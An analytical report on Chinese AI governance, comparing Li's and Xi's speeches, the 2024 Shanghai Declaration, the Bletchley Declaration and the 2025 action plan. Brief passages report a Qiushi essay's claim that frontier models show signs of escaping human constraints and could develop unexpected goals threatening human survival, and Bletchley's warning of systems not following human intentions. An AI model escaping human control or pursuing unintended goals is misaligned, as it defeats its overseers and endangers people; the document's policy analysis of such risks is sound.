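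### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

Official language about the dangers of AI became more direct over the same period. In his 2025 speech, Li said AI must remain a tool "controlled by humans", which removes much of the ambiguity of "controllable". Xi went further in July 2026, asking for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control".

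Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had publicly linked loss of control (失控) to AI in particular. He had used the term in January, but about future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which might point to a worry about flaws in the design of models. But she does not think the speech shows that China's leaders share the fear of AI safety researchers abroad that a very capable system could pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay in the Party's top theory journal the day before the speech had described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

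Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Safety used to come near the end of leaders' speeches, in a catch-all line with other governance topics, which fairly describes Li's 2024 address. Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributes the shift to Chinese models getting close to the frontier. Chinese officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as remote while China's own lagged behind, but she argues that a country that wants to lead now has to engage with the fears of others. She leaves open whether the change is sincere and whether action will follow.

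The second point is open to doubt. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He expects proposals about loss of control to get little support in Beijing, and thinks cooperation against criminals who misuse AI has better prospects. If he is right, Chinese regulators are still mainly concerned with chatbots giving forbidden answers, whatever Xi says in public.

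The Qiushi essay of November 2026 is harder to reconcile with Arcesati's doubts. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop goals that humans do not expect, which could threaten human survival. This is very close to the fear that Arcesati could not find in Xi's speech. Qiushi's editors also kept the passage in a shorter web version on 27 November, so it was unlikely to be a mistake.

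The warning, though, takes up one sentence in a long discussion of deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and inequality between countries, and the essay is not a policy. Qing Yuan asks for red lines and for AI to stay under human control. But because rival powers do not trust each other, Qing Yuan recommends that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

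## The Shanghai Declaration and how it relates to the speech

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is about a thousand words long, and most of its sentences begin with "we". The text does not define "we", so it is hard to tell who promised what.

### Who issued it

Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, announced the declaration at the opening ceremony where Li spoke. Accounts differ on whose document it was. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the conference "issued" it. Cao wrote that the event "adopted" it, which suggests that delegates approved the text, but China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), published in the same newspaper on the same day, reported that the city released it. "Adopted" is probably too strong, since no known report describes a vote and Chen presented a finished text on the first day.

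The official English version of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) has no signatures and names no countries. No other source is known to list the states that endorsed it.

"We" could therefore mean everyone at the conference, including companies and professors. It could also mean the 30-odd governments at the ministerial roundtable, though Concordia AI describes the roundtable and the declaration separately and does not link them. Or it could mean the hosts, which UNIDO lists as eight central Chinese bodies and the city government. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) attributes the declaration's positions to China.

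The Chinese hosts most likely wrote the declaration in the name of the conference. The best clue is at the end of the text, where "we" look forward to "positive responses from governments", scientists and industry. Chen said almost the same thing when he announced it. If 30 governments had already agreed to the declaration, they would have had less reason to ask governments for a response. The 2026 conference avoided this ambiguity by issuing a *Chair's Statement* (Jiemian, 2026), a form diplomats use when the host takes responsibility for the wording.

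A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and no state visibly consented to the Shanghai Declaration, so it does not appear to bind any state. Even if states had signed it, there would be little to enforce. For example, the declaration promises to "closely watch and mitigate" the effect of AI on employment, but sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough. WAICO, by contrast, has a founding agreement that its members signed.

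### The text beside the speech

The declaration has five parts. Part one, on developing AI, is the longest and covers research, data, industry, training and the equal rights of countries. Part two deals with safety and part three with governance. The last two are short and cover public participation and the use of AI to improve people's lives. The table compares the main points of Li's speech, as given in the readout, with the declaration.

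| Subject | Li's speech | Shanghai Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cross-border flow | "Free and orderly" flow in accordance with the law |
| Equipment | Free trade | Fair distribution of AI infrastructure; no technical barriers |
| Supply chains | Keep them secure and stable | Not mentioned |
| Developing countries | Capacity-building, with access to networks, computing power and data | More representation and a stronger voice; North-South and South-South cooperation |
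| Equal treatment | An open, fair and non-discriminatory environment | Equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries |
| International body | A mechanism with universal participation | A mechanism of global scope, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Aim | Safe, reliable and controllable AI | The same, plus fairness |

The declaration asks for less on data than Li did. It drops the word "cross-border" and adds a reference to the law without specifying whose. A government could review every large transfer of data before it leaves the country and still call the flow orderly and lawful. This wording suits China, which requires such reviews for some data.

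The wording on equipment is also weaker. In trade law, "technical barriers" usually means product standards and testing rules that keep imports out, whereas the American chip controls block exports. The drafters probably meant barriers to technology, but a US official could accept the sentence as written without changing any chip rule, which would be harder with "free trade in equipment."

The governance section of the Shanghai Declaration gives the UN the leading role, which the speech did not do. It calls the UN the "main channel", which leaves room for other channels, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that China later proposed.

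The most surprising difference is in the treatment of developing countries. The words "capacity-building" and "divide", the subjects of Li's second suggestion, don't appear in the English declaration. The declaration promises training around the world but doesn't mention cheap AI services for small firms and ordinary people. This may be because officials settled the text before the UN vote on China's capacity-building resolution. The speech therefore contains more of China's 2024 offer to poorer countries than the declaration does.

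### What the declaration adds

The declaration goes further than the readout on safety. It encourages countries to test AI according to its risk, so a program that sorts holiday photos would face fewer checks than one that runs a power station. It also calls for ethical review of research and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Tracing could mean identifying the model that produced a forged video, or finding the data behind a refused loan. These need different tools, such as a hidden mark in the video file or good records at the bank, and the declaration does not specify which.

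The phrase "human decision-making and supervision" is narrower than the red line on human control that Li drew at Davos, though it resembles it. In the English text, the phrase qualifies a promise to use AI to prevent AI risks. It therefore means that humans should supervise AI used to guard against other AI, such as a filter that searches for malware, not that people must control every system.

Unlike the readout, the declaration lists hacking, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs as kinds of misuse. Most governments would agree about hacking and terrorism. Disinformation is more contentious because a government can apply the label to accurate reports it dislikes. The declaration gives no common definition of the term, and its only condition is that action against disinformation respect international and domestic law.

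The Shanghai Declaration also promises to include the public in decisions about AI through consultations and surveys. The readout of Li's speech contains nothing similar.

### Obeying the law of the receiving country

The declaration calls on cross-border AI suppliers to obey the receiving country's laws and respect its economic and social system, religious and cultural traditions, and values. This clause could have large practical effects if governments applied it. TechNode, citing the People's Daily, described it as a duty for companies. The idea comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, whose Chinese text is stricter and also calls on suppliers to accept the receiving country's jurisdiction.

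An American company might run a chatbot that will argue for Taiwan's independence. The service would be legal in the United States, but Chinese regulators, who have to approve public chatbots, would reject it. Under the clause, the company would have to change the chatbot or stay out of China. Companies already have to obey local law wherever they do business, so this requirement is not very radical. The clause would also require a Chinese company to accept a European ban on its chatbot over privacy. But the preceding paragraph of the declaration demands equal treatment for all countries "without any form of discrimination". Beijing could cite that paragraph to object to the ban, and nobody has the job of settling such a dispute.

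The clause is harder to apply to open-source models. A developer in Hangzhou might publish a model that someone downloads, without the developer's knowledge, in a country that bans it. If the clause covers such downloads, the developer would have to comply with every country's laws before publishing. If it covers only services aimed at a particular country, open-source publishing stays workable but the ban is easy to get around. The second reading seems more sensible, given how much Chinese companies rely on open-source releases, but the wording allows both.

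"Values" are also a problem because, unlike laws, they are not written down in one place, and a government and its citizens may disagree about them. The clause also mentions "applicable international law", which could protect people in countries that have accepted human rights treaties. But the declaration never mentions human rights, so it offers little to citizens whose government bans a chatbot to prevent criticism of the government.

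### Comparison with Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China also joined, does mention human rights. It differs more from the Shanghai Declaration in the dangers it emphasizes. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) concentrates on "frontier" AI, meaning very capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and of control problems when a system does not follow human intentions. It gives the companies that build such models a particularly strong responsibility for testing them.

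The Shanghai Declaration contains none of this. The dangers it spells out come mostly from people who misuse AI, or from familiar side effects such as lost privacy and lost jobs. The declaration's term "controllability" is as open to interpretation as the word "controllable" in Li's speech.

Chinese officials knew the Bletchley language. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that China had signed a text about catastrophic risk. The day after Chen's announcement, a senior Shanghai official, Zhuang Mudi, cited the Bletchley Declaration at a safety forum during the conference, according to Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, spoke there about loss of control and existential risk. Shine's *Call for international cooperation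 in growth and governance of AI* (2024) reported that Thomas Coughlin, president of the engineers' association IEEE, also raised loss of control at the conference.

The drafters therefore probably left frontier risk out on purpose, perhaps because they were writing for countries more worried about access to AI. The omission does not mean that China had abandoned what it agreed to at Bletchley. Beijing seems to have judged each text separately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, records that China did not sign the declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did sign the one in Paris the following year.

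On help for developing countries, the Bletchley Declaration refers to both capacity-building and the digital divide, which the Shanghai Declaration does not, even though Bletchley came from a British summit on safety. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, nevertheless gave Bletchley zero out of two for its emphasis on closing the global divide, which seems a little harsh. They also scored 15 texts and institutions on a scale that adds points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts points for emphasis on rights and safety. Bletchley scored −1 and China's 2023 Initiative +1.5. They did not score the Shanghai Declaration. It would probably fall near the Initiative, since it repeats many of the same principles, but somewhat closer to the middle because a whole part of it concerns safety.

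Neither the Shanghai Declaration nor the Bletchley Declaration is legally binding. The Shanghai Declaration has no list of governments for others to join, but the Bletchley Declaration lists those that took part, so a journalist can ask any of them what they have done about it. New Zealand added its name to the Bletchley list in October 2024.

### Cai Cuihong's defence and its difficulties

Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024) that the declaration encourages broad participation because it does not limit cooperation to "membership", and that this makes global governance less fragmented. She also describes it as extending and implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative. She sees much in common between it and the Bletchley Declaration, especially on international cooperation,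 but says China's texts put more weight on respecting each country's path of development and opposing ideological divisions.

Cai has a point about openness. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 mostly by rich countries, defines itself by its members' shared democratic values, which leaves little room for China. A text that doesn't require those values is easier for more governments to use. But she goes too far when she writes that China's documents do not shape the agenda around its own interests. The passages on technical barriers and discrimination fit China's position in the chip dispute fairly well.

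Cai's claim about implementation is the weakest part of the case. She calls the declaration's strategies "concrete", but they are mostly aims. The declaration sets no deadlines, gives no ministry or international body a task, and provides for nobody to check progress, so it would be impossible to say five years later whether its promises had been kept. For example, it promises "cooperation platforms" for technology transfer without saying who will run them, who will pay or what they will transfer.

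Cai writes that the next step is difficult for China because it has long been behind in building international mechanisms and has no rule-making communities comparable to NATO or the Quad, the security grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. China has many research partnerships with other countries, but they focus on technology and products. She thinks ideological bias and a lack of platforms then hold back good Chinese proposals. This is in some tension with her praise for the absence of membership. NATO and the Quad can coordinate their members partly because it is clear who those members are and what each has agreed to do.

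A better defence is that loose texts can prepare the way for stricter ones. At a Fudan seminar in September 2025, Cai recommended building consensus issue by issue through soft law, meaning rules that states follow without a legal duty. That approach takes time. A report on the year after the Shanghai Declaration, presented at the same seminar, still listed trust between countries and the alignment of rules and standards as primary tasks, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Trends in Global AI Innovation Governance* (2025). Li had asked for the same alignment in 2024.

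### What the 2025 action plan made more specific

The next WAIC produced a longer text, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). It makes capacity-building central again and gives examples of what countries leading in AI could do, including joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets. It also pays special attention to the digital rights of women and children.

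The plan is also more specific about institutions. The declaration backed the UN in general terms, while the plan supports a UN scientific panel on AI and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. For technical standards, it names the International Telecommunication Union and the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC.

On safety, the plan proposes that countries share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and recognise one another's safety assessments. With mutual recognition, a developer whose model had passed a test in Brazil would not need to repeat it in Malaysia. This would save money, but only if Malaysia trusted the Brazilian testers and the two governments had agreed on what counts as a pass. The plan also proposes regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as hospitals and schools.

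Two subjects in the plan are largely new. The declaration mentioned energy only as something AI could help manage, while the plan calls for standards on how much energy and water AI itself uses. The plan also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology. Governments have a good deal of discretion over what counts as "non-sensitive", as China's draft export controls of October 2026 later showed.

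The plan still has no timetable and still doesn't make clear who "we" refers to. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) welcomed the detail on safety but doubted the plan's practical effect, because it was issued in the conference's name and identified no government body to carry it out. China partly addressed this concern in July 2026, when its state planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, joined other departments in issuing a new plan for international cooperation on AI, as described in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).
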